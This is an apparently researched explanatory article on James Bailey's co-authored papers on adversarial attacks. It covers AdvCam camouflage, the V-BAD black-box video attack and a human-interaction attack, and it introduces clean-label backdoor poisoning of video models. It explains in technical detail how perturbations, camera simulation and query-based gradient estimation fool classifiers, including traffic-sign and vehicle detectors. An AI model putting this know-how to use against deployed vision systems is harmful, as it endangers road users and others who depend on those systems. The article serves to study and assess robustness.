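# James Bailey's co-authored research on physical-world and video adversarial attacks

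## What do these papers study, and what was James Bailey's part in them?

James Bailey is a computer scientist who worked at the University of Melbourne and now heads a department at Monash University. Between 2019 and 2021 he co-wrote four papers on attacks against AI systems that process camera images, classify video or respond to human movement. Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong.

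The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a picture that an image classifier labelled correctly and changed its pixels by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the classifier labelled the second one "gibbon", according to the picture's caption in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

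Researchers call such a change a perturbation, and it differs from random noise in that every part of it pushes the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues computed how the classifier's error J would respond to a slight change in each pixel of the image x. They kept only the direction of each response, brighter or darker, and moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error:

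x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

They attributed the large effect of such a small change to the number of pixels. If a model simply adds up n weighted inputs, with weights of average size m, the coordinated change shifts the total by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness.

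### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen in advance, which is harder. The attack success rate, or the share of attempts that succeed, means little without knowing which kind of attack it describes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that ImageNet, the photo collection behind many of these experiments, has such fine categories that an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

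Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate the best perturbation directly, as with the panda. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs, called queries, and read the outputs, so they have to infer from many queries which changes help. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents V-BAD, a black-box attack that uses only the model's top label and that label's probability.

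In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only part of the model, such as its architecture. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, built their attack, AdvCam, on one copy of a standard image classifier and tested it on a second copy with the same architecture, trained separately. To succeed in this test, the attack had to transfer, meaning it had to work against a model other than the one it was built on. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adversarial examples often transfer between models with different architectures and training data.

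A digital attack feeds altered pixels straight to the model. In a physical-world attack, the attacker can only alter the scene that a camera records, for instance by putting up a poster or a sticker.

### Why cameras and video make attacks harder

In a physical-world attack, the attacker changes a real object, which the model receives as a camera image. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties this creates. Distance and angle change as a car approaches a sign, and light and weather vary. A printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly, and a sensor may not register a very faint change. The attacker also cannot control the background, whereas a digital attack can alter it as well as the object.

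Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed ordinary and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, cropped the pictures out automatically and ran a classifier on them, using 102 images for each condition. At its strongest setting, which let each pixel change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the one-step method from the panda example cut accuracy to 36.3% on the original files and 36.4% on the photographs, so on average the attack remained about as effective. A more refined method took many small steps towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. It cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs, not far below the 71.1% for unaltered images printed and photographed in the same way. The finer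 perturbation was weakened because it depended on exact pixel values, which the camera did not preserve.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a repeat of the Kurakin experiment in which the only change was that the attack took account of the classifier's predictions on images that had already been printed and photographed. Perturbations of 2 to 16 out of 255 survived, and in many cases accuracy fell to zero, while the same methods without this correction failed. Duan and colleagues' conclusion that physical-world attacks need large perturbations because cameras miss small ones now looks too strong as a general rule. The new evidence comes from 113 iPhone photos of printed pages, so it is less informative about a road sign at thirty metres. It does indicate that the obstacle is more the distortion from printing and photographing than the small size of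 the perturbations.

Video poses a different problem because it has so many input values. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels, each consisting of 150,528 numbers. A clip of 64 such frames has about 9.6 million. This is only a minor difficulty for a white-box attacker, who can find the right direction to change every value with one calculation. If anything, the εmn argument suggests that more inputs make a model more vulnerable.

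The black-box attacker has to find those directions by trial. Jiang and colleagues estimated that existing black-box attacks needed roughly 10,000 queries for a tiny image and 100,000 for an ImageNet photograph, and that video would generally take a hundred times more. On that estimate, a single clip could need millions of queries, which they considered impractical in time and money. They designed V-BAD to reduce that number.

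*Adversarial Interaction Attack* (Koren, Ke and colleagues, 2021) attacks models that receive a person's movement as a stick figure, with a short list of joint positions for each frame. Changes to this data are hard to hide because it contains few values, and a joint that jumps from one frame to the next immediately looks wrong.

### Physical-world attacks before 2019

Kurakin and colleagues had done nothing to help their perturbations survive the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the camera into the calculation. Their method looks for an altered object x′ that maximises

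E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a randomly drawn view of the object, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and E is the average over many such views. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class. The second penalises visible difference from the original object x, and λ sets the balance between the two. The team 3D-printed a turtle with colours computed this way and took 100 photos of it from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, some other wrong class in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball with the target "espresso" was labelled espresso in 59 of 100 photos. A wider range of views generally required a larger perturbation.

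In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) no longer tried to hide the change. They optimised a small, garish sticker over many pictures, positions and rotations, so that an attacker could print it without knowing what scene it would be used in. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photo of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table. They argued that an attacker may not care whether the sticker is visible, because many systems run without anyone checking the inputs. The sticker had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

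Eykholt and colleagues applied similar ideas to a real stop sign. Their method, RP2, optimises a perturbation over real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, and confines it to a few black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. They tested it on a classifier they had built and trained themselves, which mistook the stop sign for a speed limit sign, as they intended, in every image taken in the lab and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Shepherd reports in *Three Paper Thursday*, a short review of the exchange, that the attack never succeeded when Lu and colleagues ran the team's images and videos through two off-the-shelf object detectors, which locate objects in a scene as well as naming them.

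When Bailey and his colleagues began this work, some attacks still worked when seen through a camera, but they were generally conspicuous. They lacked naturalness, which is how ordinary an altered object or image looks to people. Duan and colleagues call this stealthiness. All the published video attacks that Jiang and colleagues could find assumed white-box access.

### Bailey and the four papers

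Bailey is Professor and Head of the Department of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence at Monash University. He is a former Australian Research Council Future Fellow with a particular interest in the assurance, certification and safety of machine-learning systems (Monash University, *James Bailey*). He came to Monash from senior posts at the University of Melbourne, including an associate deanship in graduate research (Monash University, *Leadership team*). He took his PhD at Melbourne and is still an Honorary Professorial Fellow there (University of Melbourne, *Prof James Bailey*).

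Three of the four papers study adversarial examples. The fourth, by Zhao and colleagues, studies a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data and later activates with a trigger pattern. AdvCam is the only one of the four attacks that its authors printed out and photographed.

| Paper | First author | Where it appeared | Bailey's place | What the attacker has |
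|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (V-BAD) | Linxi Jiang, with equal credit to Xingjun Ma | ACM Multimedia 2019 | 4th of 5 | Queries only |
| Duan and colleagues (AdvCam) | Ranjie Duan | CVPR 2020, a leading computer vision conference | 4th of 6 | A separately trained copy of the same architecture |
| Zhao and colleagues (video backdoor) | Shihao Zhao | CVPR 2020 | 4th of 6 | The architecture, the training data and a way to slip altered videos into it |
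| Koren and colleagues (interaction attack) | Nodens Koren | Preprint, January 2021; later an ICML workshop | 4th of 5 in the preprint | The whole model in some tests, black-box access in others |

ML Anthology's *Bailey, James* listing puts him last of five authors on the workshop version of the interaction attack paper. Machine-learning papers usually name the person who did most of the work first and often a supervisor last, so his position suggests a senior collaborator more than the leader of the projects. That is only an inference from convention, and an author list cannot show who had which idea. Xingjun Ma, who co-wrote all four papers and was a corresponding author of three, is probably the main link between them. Ma was at Melbourne for the first three and at Deakin University by the fourth. Yu-Gang Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai co-wrote the two papers on video recognition.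 The claims in all four papers belong to the teams jointly.

Bailey also worked on defence in the same period. His University of Melbourne publication list includes a 2019 paper on adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them. His later work on robustness includes X-Transfer (ICML 2025), an attack on the image-and-text model CLIP, and GeoDetect (2026), a method for detecting adversarial inputs to vision-language models. The ML Anthology listing also includes a 2019 paper on learning in zero-sum games by a different James Bailey.

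All four teams present their attacks as a way to find weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Jiang and colleagues offer V-BAD as a tool for evaluating and improving the robustness of video models. Zhao and colleagues hope their attack will serve as a strong baseline for people building more robust video models to test against. Koren and colleagues want to draw attention to risks in systems where people and AI agents respond to each other, and to the need for defences. Duan and colleagues propose AdvCam for testing robustness, especially against the large perturbations that physical-world attacks tend to use.

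They also propose using AdvCam to protect private information from automated recognition, but the evidence for this use is weaker. In their privacy experiment, a camouflaged logo on a sports jersey changed the classifier's answer from "jersey" to "Irish terrier". This shows that a printed logo can stop one kind of classifier from recognizing a garment. They did not test whether it can hide the wearer's identity, which would require defeating a system that finds or identifies people.

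## How can a printed attack look natural and still fool a classifier?

AdvCam sets no limit on how much an object may change, as long as the change looks ordinary, like rust on a street sign or a logo on a shirt. The attacker supplies a photo of the object, marks the region to alter and picks a style image whose look the region should copy. An optimisation program then adjusts the region's pixels until they resemble the style image and the classifier misidentifies the object.

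### The four terms of the loss

The program minimises a single number, the loss, which Duan and colleagues build from four terms:

L = L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λ · L_adv

The style, content and smoothness terms control how the picture looks to people, while the adversarial term L_adv controls how the classifier labels it. λ sets the weight of the adversarial term relative to the other three.

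The style term comes from neural style transfer, a technique for repainting a photo in the manner of another picture. An image classifier contains layers of small pattern detectors, called features, and each feature produces a map of where its pattern occurs in the picture. The Gram matrix of a layer is a table with one entry for every pair of features. Each entry is calculated by multiplying the two maps point by point and adding up the results, so it is large if the two patterns tend to occur in the same places. Adding up over the whole picture discards the positions but keeps information like "brown occurs together with fine vertical lines", which is true of any piece of the same wood.

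L_style is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the altered picture and those of the style image, summed over all the convolutional layers of the network. The altered region can therefore look like weathered wood without copying any particular plank. The approach probably works because many arrangements of grain have nearly the same style, so the program can search among them for one that fools the classifier. The network that supplies the features can be any public model, and doesn't have to be the one under attack.

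The content term compares the original and altered pictures in the deeper layers of the network, where features respond to whole shapes more than to texture. It stops the new style from destroying what the region showed before, such as the markings on a traffic sign. An attacker can leave out the content term if the region is blank. The smoothness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Duan and colleagues found that it only slightly improved how their examples looked, but they recommend it for printed attacks because earlier work on adversarial spectacle frames found that it helps a pattern survive being photographed.

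For an untargeted attack, L_adv is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so minimising it drives that probability down. A targeted attack also has to raise the probability of the chosen wrong class:

L_adv = log p(correct) − log p(target)

### Dropping the limit on size

Most digital attacks stay invisible by limiting how much any pixel may change. The standard example is PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeats the panda method in many small steps and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the limit ε. With a limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a white pixel on a sign can become slightly grey, but not the brown of a rust stain. A limit high enough to allow the stain also allows coloured noise that anyone would notice. Once a perturbation is large, its size is therefore a poor measure of how suspicious it looks.

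AdvCam replaces the limit on pixel changes with the style term, so a pixel can go from white to brown if the region as a whole looks like rust. This matters most for printed attacks, because faint changes may be lost when the attack is printed and photographed, though some can be made to survive.

### Confining the change and preparing it for a camera

A mask keeps the change inside the region the attacker marked. After each optimisation step, the program restores every pixel outside the mask to its original value. The region can be in the middle of the object, near its edge or off the object. In one digital example, a doctored price tag made the classifier label a revolver "toilet tissue". In another, posters on a wall made it label a minivan parked in front of the wall "traffic light".

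For printed attacks, the program also simulates what a camera might see. It rotates and resizes the altered picture, shifts its colours to imitate changes in lighting and places it on a random real background. The full problem then becomes

min over x′ of [ L_style + L_content + L_smooth + max over T of λ · L_adv(o + T(x′)) ]

where x′ is the altered picture, T is one combination of rotation, resizing and colour shift, and o is the background. Athalye and colleagues, who introduced this kind of simulation, averaged over the views. The AdvCam formula instead takes the view in which the attack does worst, so in principle a pattern has to work in all of them. The simulated views do not include folds in cloth or the distortion of a flat sign seen from the side, so the attack has no specific preparation for either.

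### How often the attack succeeds on digital images

Duan and colleagues ran their grey-box test with two copies of VGG-19, a 2014 image classifier, trained separately on ImageNet. This is a mild test of transfer because the two networks have the same architecture and training images.

The team attacked 2,000 randomly selected ImageNet images from 50 categories, varying λ from 1,000 to 10,000 and the altered region from 40 by 40 pixels to 120 by 120. Raising λ alone increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the region alone increased it by up to 40%. On the 224-by-224 pictures that VGG-19 normally takes, the smallest region covers about 3% of the image and the largest, which gave the strongest attacks, about 29%. Untargeted attacks were much easier than targeted ones. The team chose styles and positions at random, so a careful attacker might get higher success rates.

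### Whether people find the images natural

For their human study, Duan and colleagues took 150 ImageNet images from five categories and ran targeted attacks on each, using AdvCam, PGD and the adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues (AdvPatch) separately. Each category had a fixed target. For example, the classifier had to label a mailbox as an "entertainment center". For AdvCam, they took the style from another random image of the same category and raised λ until the attack worked. They removed the failed attacks, leaving 122 examples from AdvCam, 132 from PGD and 101 from AdvPatch.

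The researchers recruited 130 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them the images one at a time in random order. The participants made 1,953 judgements of whether an image was "natural and realistic".

| Attack | Successful examples, out of 150 | Judged natural and realistic |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% ± 1.53 |
| PGD, limit 16 out of 255 | 132 | 77.3% ± 1.53 |
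| AdvPatch | 101 | 19.0% ± 1.68 |

AdvCam's advantage over AdvPatch is too large to be due to chance, but its 3.4-point lead over PGD is only about one and a half standard errors, if that is what the ± figures are. Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD at this setting. Matching PGD is still notable for an attack with no limit on the size of its changes.

Duan and colleagues don't report showing participants any unaltered photographs, so it is unclear whether 80.7% is close to the score an ordinary picture would get. The participants also rated only digital images, not printed ones, even though the main argument for AdvCam is that it can hide printed attacks.

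### Three printed tests

For the physical-world tests, Duan and colleagues photographed an object with a Google Pixel 2 phone, computed the attack and printed it on A3 or A4 paper. They put the paper on the object or in its place, then took 20 photos with the same phone from various angles and distances.

In one test, a pattern disguised as wood texture made the classifier output "street sign". PGD also achieved this, but only with a perturbation limit of 128 out of 255, which made its pattern conspicuous. In the jersey test, a logo of the cartoon character Pikachu made the classifier output "Irish terrier", while PGD failed at every limit the researchers tried. In the last test, stains in three different styles made the classifier label a street sign "barbershop". The researchers did not compare the method with other attacks in this test.

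The paper defines a physical success rate as the share of these photos that fool the second network, but it gives no overall figure. It shows successful photos, some with high confidence for the wrong class, so AdvCam can work through a camera. Someone assessing the risk would most want to know whether a typical pattern works in 19 photos out of 20 or only five, and the paper doesn't report this. Even if it did, one phone model and three scenes would be a narrow basis for a general rate.

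Duan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker still has to choose the region and style by hand, and suggest automating this with software that divides a picture into its objects. They leave object detectors, image segmentation and defences to future work.

### An independent test of naturalness

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical-world attacks and found 20 that had been presented as natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 had no experiment to support that claim, and only five had been tested on people. AdvCam's claim to look natural is therefore better supported than most, but the five human studies used very different methods and often had no natural images for comparison.

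Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset as a common test. They applied five attacks to a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and added a clean car and one with harmless paintwork. They varied the background, light, angle and distance to produce 2,688 images. They then recruited 126 people on a university campus to rate the images' naturalness from 1 to 5 after viewing each one for 2.5 seconds. Every image received at least ten ratings.

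Clean cars averaged 3.93 for naturalness, while MeshAdv, the most natural of the five attacks, averaged 2.77. AdvCam scored below both MeshAdv and UPC, a 2020 attack that hides its pattern in a picture, such as one of a bird. But AdvCam looked more natural than UPC at 10 metres and from certain angles, so a study with a different mix of views could have ranked AdvCam above UPC. Changing the viewing conditions alone could improve naturalness by up to 34.73%.

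PAN's tests probably put AdvCam at a disadvantage compared with the original experiments. PAN tested cars in a simulator, while Duan and colleagues used photographs of many kinds of object. Li and colleagues also lacked the original style image, so they used a similar picture of Pikachu from the internet. A cartoon character looks more natural on a jersey than on a car, and the test included none of the stains that suit AdvCam best.

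The choice of picture explains only part of the gap. When Li and colleagues replaced Pikachu with a cat, the picture that raters found most natural, AdvCam's score rose by 6.01%. The score started below 2.77, so it would still have been about a point below the clean car's. A rust or mud style might have done better, but nobody has tested that on PAN.

It is also unclear how well ratings from a simulator apply to real scenes. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict human ratings of how natural an image looks. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings on images from the CARLA simulator, but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs.

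### Later attempts at a natural look

Another attack in PAN comes from *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). It starts from a picture that would make sense on a car and penalises any departure from it. The penalty for the same departure is 81 times larger along the picture's outlines than elsewhere, because people rely on shapes to recognise things. Wang, Liu and colleagues expected the result to escape human attention, but when Li and colleagues tracked their raters' eyes, they found that people looked at these cars no differently from cars with other attacks. They did find that images seemed less natural when people's gaze settled on the car, so escaping attention may help an attack look natural, even if this one did not achieve it.

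Most later methods rely on image generators. A generator is trained to produce realistic pictures, so an attacker can search among its outputs instead of adjusting pixels directly. *AdvTiles* (2026) traces this approach in attacks on person detectors from 2021 onwards, along with a separate line of work that prints camouflage patterns on clothing. Its own method builds the pattern from learnable tiles, which keeps the cloth looking like ordinary camouflage.

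In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) present the attack most similar to AdvCam's stained signs. They trained a generator on 4,529 pictures of traffic signs, about half of them damaged, and then searched for a form of damage that makes a classifier fail. On a scale of 1 to 5, their 32 participants rated the realism of real signs at 4.17 on average and that of the adversarially damaged signs at 3.66. Attacks using laser beams and shadows scored 2.17 and 1.66. The damaged signs scored about half a point below real ones, while the best attack in PAN scored more than a point below, although the two results are not directly comparable because one study used small pictures of signs and the other used simulated street scenes.

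Irshad and colleagues left AdvCam out of their comparison of success rates, objecting that it is tied to VGG-19 and needs a style image for every target, with no clear rule for choosing one. The VGG-19 objection seems overstated, since other teams have adapted AdvCam to different models. Duan and colleagues had already conceded the style-image limitation, which makes any comparison depend on the tester's choice of styles.

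An attack image can also score high for naturalness because people still see a real sign in it. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate images that a detector classifies as traffic signs but people do not. They asked 121 participants whether each image was likely to appear in daily life. For their own attack, DiffSign, 41% said yes, compared with 12% to 18% for three of the four rival attacks. The fourth scored 63%, but 68% of participants thought it contained a real stop sign, so it had failed to hide the sign from people.

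Other recent studies test changes meant to be invisible. *IAP* (2025) reports that 28 people with a machine-learning background, shown attacked and clean images side by side, picked out its patches 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for patches made with a version of PGD. Including clean images makes the design more informative than that of the AdvCam study, but the participants saw digital images, and a change that faint may not survive printing. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) also included clean images when it tested Diff-PGD, which uses an image generator to keep PGD's changes realistic. People found Diff-PGD stealthier than plain PGD when both could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255.

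Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct later test of AdvCam in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They adapted AdvCam to attack object detectors, which Duan and colleagues had not tried, and compared it with Diff-PGD and their new method. All three methods repaint a vehicle to match either its immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as trees. The table shows the detectors' average precision on ordinary photographs, a score out of 100 that falls as a detector misses more vehicles or raises more false alarms.

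| Vehicle's appearance | Faster R-CNN, matched to surroundings | Faster R-CNN, matched to scene | ViTDet, matched to surroundings | ViTDet, matched to scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.6 | 85.6 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| New method, repainting only | 67.2 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 72.1 |
| AdvCam | 64.7 | 66.4 | 70.5 | 68.3 |
| Diff-PGD | 61.1 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| New method, full attack | 15.0 | 16.6 | 19.2 | 12.5 |

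The adapted AdvCam did only about as well as repainting a vehicle with no adversarial term, so most of its effect on detectors may have come from the unusual paintwork. The comparison is rough because the repainting came from a different method and Fang and colleagues had to feed AdvCam square samples of the style. They also had an interest in their own method doing well. Still, detectors seem much harder for AdvCam to fool than the VGG-19 classifier it was designed around.

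Fang and colleagues also report that people preferred AdvCam in only 10.4% of cases when the vehicle had to match its surroundings and 3.0% when it had to match the scene. They asked people which vehicle best matched the style of the reference, so these figures measure how well each method copies a style. They also asked which vehicle looked most natural, but only in comparisons between versions of their own method.

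Making an attack look natural still appears to weaken it. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) say that fooling the model, escaping human notice and working under varied conditions are conflicting goals, and that existing attacks usually compromise between them. Irshad and colleagues found that heavier damage to a sign fooled classifiers more often but left the sign looking less like the original. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports that its vehicle camouflage still worked with a naturalness constraint but became less effective at certain viewing angles.

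## How can a system that watches video or movement be fooled?

A printed attack has to work when captured by a camera and look ordinary to people nearby. V-BAD is a digital attack, so it avoids both problems. The difficulty is working out which direction to change millions of values in a video, using only the model's top label and that label's probability.

### One step of V-BAD

The attacker wants to know the gradient g, a list with one number for every value in the video. Each number measures how a small change to that value would affect the attack's loss, which falls as the model gets closer to the wrong answer. V-BAD estimates g, uses the estimate to change the video slightly, and repeats.

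Each step begins with a rough perturbation derived from image models. Jiang and colleagues run every frame through three public classifiers trained on ImageNet and calculate which way to push each pixel to give the frame misleading features. An untargeted attack pushes the features towards those of random noise, while a targeted attack pushes them towards those of a frame from a video of the target class. The researchers keep only the direction of each push, and this stage requires no queries.

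V-BAD then divides each frame of the borrowed pattern into an 8 by 8 grid of patches. Each patch gets a single weight, which sets how strongly to apply the pattern there and whether to reverse it. For example, in a clip of 32 colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker has to estimate 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights instead of about 4.8 million colour values.

To estimate them, V-BAD uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a way of finding a gradient by trial. It draws a random set of weights δ, applies them very faintly and queries the target model, then queries again with the opposite weights. After 24 such pairs, or 48 queries, it combines the results:

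v ≈ (1/λσ) · Σₖ δₖ · ℓ(x + σUδₖ)

Here x is the current video, U applies the weights to the patches, σ sets how faint the trial is, λ is the number of queries and ℓ is the loss. Weights that lower the loss count in one direction and weights that raise it count in the other. (The actual program uses a ranking of the losses instead of their raw values.)

Finally, V-BAD takes one PGD step, moving every value in the video by a small amount α in the direction that should lower the loss:

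x ← x − α · sign(Uv)

This update uses only signs, so the size of a weight doesn't matter. In effect, V-BAD adds either the borrowed pattern or its reverse to each patch.

Targeted attacks need a different starting point, because the attacker can see the target class's probability only when that class is the model's top prediction. V-BAD starts from a video that belongs to the target class and gradually changes it to resemble the original video, while checking that the model still predicts the target class.

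### Why a few thousand weights can be enough

Write uₘ for the borrowed pattern in patch m, scaled to length 1 and set to zero everywhere else. By the chain rule, a small increase in that patch's weight changes the loss at the rate uₘ · g. With perfect estimates of these rates, the combined perturbation would be

ĝ = Σₘ (uₘ · g) uₘ

The patches do not overlap, so the uₘ are at right angles to each other and ĝ is the projection of g onto the subspace they span, which is the closest approximation to g that these patches allow. If every value had its own patch, ĝ would equal g. With larger patches, V-BAD has fewer numbers to estimate but misses any part of g that lies outside the subspace, so how closely ĝ matches g depends on the choice of pattern.

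Jiang and colleagues therefore used 50 videos to check how well the borrowed perturbations matched the true gradient. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average was −0.00027, so the borrowed perturbations were almost at right angles to the true gradient and pointed very slightly against it. They suggest that this reflects a large gap between image models and video models.

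V-BAD can work despite the negative figure because it can reverse the pattern in any patch. The pattern must be strongly related to the gradient within each patch, but the relation can be positive or negative, and an average over the whole video can hide it. After weighting, the similarity rose to 0.0047, compared with 0.0030 for a version that estimated every pixel separately.

Even at 0.0047, the step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. That slight alignment is enough because each step changes millions of values at once and the small effects add up, much as in the εmn argument.

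### How many queries V-BAD needed

Jiang and colleagues tested V-BAD on three collections of short clips of human actions, UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, each numbered by how many categories it has. They attacked two kinds of model: I3D, which detects patterns across space and time together, and CNN+LSTM, which extracts features from separate frames with an image network and then processes them in sequence. From each category they took one test video that the model classified correctly. They let each pixel value change by up to 5% of its range and stopped after 300,000 queries.

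| Model and dataset | Targeted success | Average queries, targeted | Untargeted success | Average queries, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 98.0% | 60,687 | 100% | 3,642 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 96.8% | 34,260 | 100% | 1,152 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 100% | 54,528 | 100% | 1,012 |
| CNN+LSTM, UCF-101 | 93.1% | 84,294 | 100% | 784 |
| CNN+LSTM, HMDB-51 | 98.0% | 44,944 | 100% | 197 |
| CNN+LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 97.0% | 70,897 | 100% | 293 |

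The averages leave out failed attacks, which makes the targeted figures look slightly better than they should. Each estimate takes 48 queries, so the untargeted attacks that used the fewest queries needed about four steps.

The targeted attacks needed about as many queries as black-box attacks on a single ImageNet photograph, and far fewer than the millions that the team's own estimate implied for video. V-BAD explains only part of that gap, because the version that estimated every pixel separately needed about 63,000 to 160,000 queries for a successful targeted attack, and V-BAD reduced this by 35% to 47%. The original expectation that video would need a hundred times more queries than images seems to have been too pessimistic.

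V-BAD improved reliability more on CNN+LSTM than on I3D. In targeted attacks on UCF-101, it succeeded 93.1% of the time against CNN+LSTM, compared with 60.4% for the pixel-by-pixel version. Against I3D, the rates were 98.0% and 96.0%. CNN+LSTM processes its frames with ResNet101, an ImageNet classifier closely related to one of the three that V-BAD borrows from. Jiang and colleagues think this similarity helped. V-BAD would probably have a smaller advantage against a video model without such an image network.

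The team also swapped out parts of V-BAD on 20 UCF-101 categories to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Average queries | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full V-BAD | 49,797 | 100% |
| Pattern borrowed from one image model instead of three | 57,361 | 100% |
| Random pattern | 107,499 | 95% |
| Fixed pattern that pushes every value the same way | 51,786 | 70% |
| Patches made of scattered pixels instead of squares | 77,881 | 100% |
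| Finite differences, another way to estimate a gradient, instead of NES | 61,585 | 70% |

The fixed pattern appears to need nearly as few queries as the borrowed one, but its average leaves out the 30% of videos on which it failed. Square patches probably help because they preserve the borrowed patterns' local structure, which scattering the pixels destroys.

### What later attacks did to the query count

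Most of V-BAD's successors were designed to narrow the search further. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) confines the perturbation to important frames and regions. It leaves more efficient targeted attacks to future work.

V-BAD treats a video as separate pictures when it borrows its perturbation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Motion-Excited Sampler*, argued that this wastes information about movement. Their attack rearranges its random trial noise so that pixels that move together get the same value. For untargeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101, it needed 4,748 queries on average, compared with 8,819 for V-BAD. For targeted attacks on I3D with Something-Something V2, a set of clips of people handling objects, it needed fewer than 25,000, compared with 71,791. V-BAD's untargeted figure is higher here than in the V-BAD paper partly because Zhang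 and colleagues allowed smaller changes and counted each failure as 60,000 queries.

Their comparison also included an image attack extended to video, which sometimes did better than V-BAD. On Something-Something V2, it needed 968 queries for an untargeted attack on I3D, while V-BAD needed 7,239. An efficient search can apparently help more than a borrowed perturbation.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, Li, Aich and colleagues (2021) introduced GEO-TRAP, an attack that reduces the search to one frame of noise that shifts and changes size as the clip plays, with only three numbers per frame describing the movement. GEO-TRAP used over 45% fewer queries on average than Motion-Excited Sampler. They report a saving of about 73.55% for targeted attacks on Jester, a set of hand-gesture videos. The savings on UCF-101 were often smaller. For example, a targeted attack on the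 C3D model still took 71,820 queries on average, down from 100,467.

A later comparison raises doubts about the steady progress these papers suggest. Wei, Wang and Yan (2023), in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, reran V-BAD and five other attacks under the same settings on four models and three datasets. They limited untargeted attacks to 15,000 queries and targeted ones to 30,000, and included failed attacks in the averages. V-BAD needed fewer queries than Motion-Excited Sampler in ten of the twelve untargeted tests, and fewer than GEO-TRAP also in ten. The ranking of these attacks therefore depends heavily on the models, settings and query limits the tester chooses.

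V-BAD did worse in the targeted tests, succeeding in only 34% to 64% of cases. This is unsurprising, since the limit was below the average number of queries that V-BAD had needed in its own paper. The new attack in the comparison, AstFocus, learns which frames and regions to change as it queries the model. It used the fewest queries in every test:

| Attack | Untargeted queries | Untargeted success | Targeted queries | Targeted success |
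|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | 1,668–5,442 | 72–92% | 15,304–23,670 | 34–64% |
| AstFocus | 851–4,224 | 90–100% | 7,319–13,970 | 74–100% |

The comparison comes from the AstFocus paper itself, so it warrants some caution, but it used the official code for V-BAD and most of the other attacks. The overall gain since 2019 seems to be only a factor of a few.

In *TenAd*, Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025) criticise V-BAD as inefficient because it perturbs the whole video. They use low-rank perturbations, which combine a few simple patterns along the video's width, height, colour and time. The simplest such perturbation for the 32-frame clip above would need only 483 numbers. They report that their attack uses fewer queries and succeeds more often than earlier black-box attacks. But *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the high number of queries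 as a challenge for this kind of attack.

An attacker can also avoid sending trial queries to the target. *FeatureFool* (2025) computes its perturbation from the internal features of public video networks and relies on that perturbation transferring to the target. It tests this attack on both classifiers and language models that accept video.

### Planting a backdoor with correctly labelled videos

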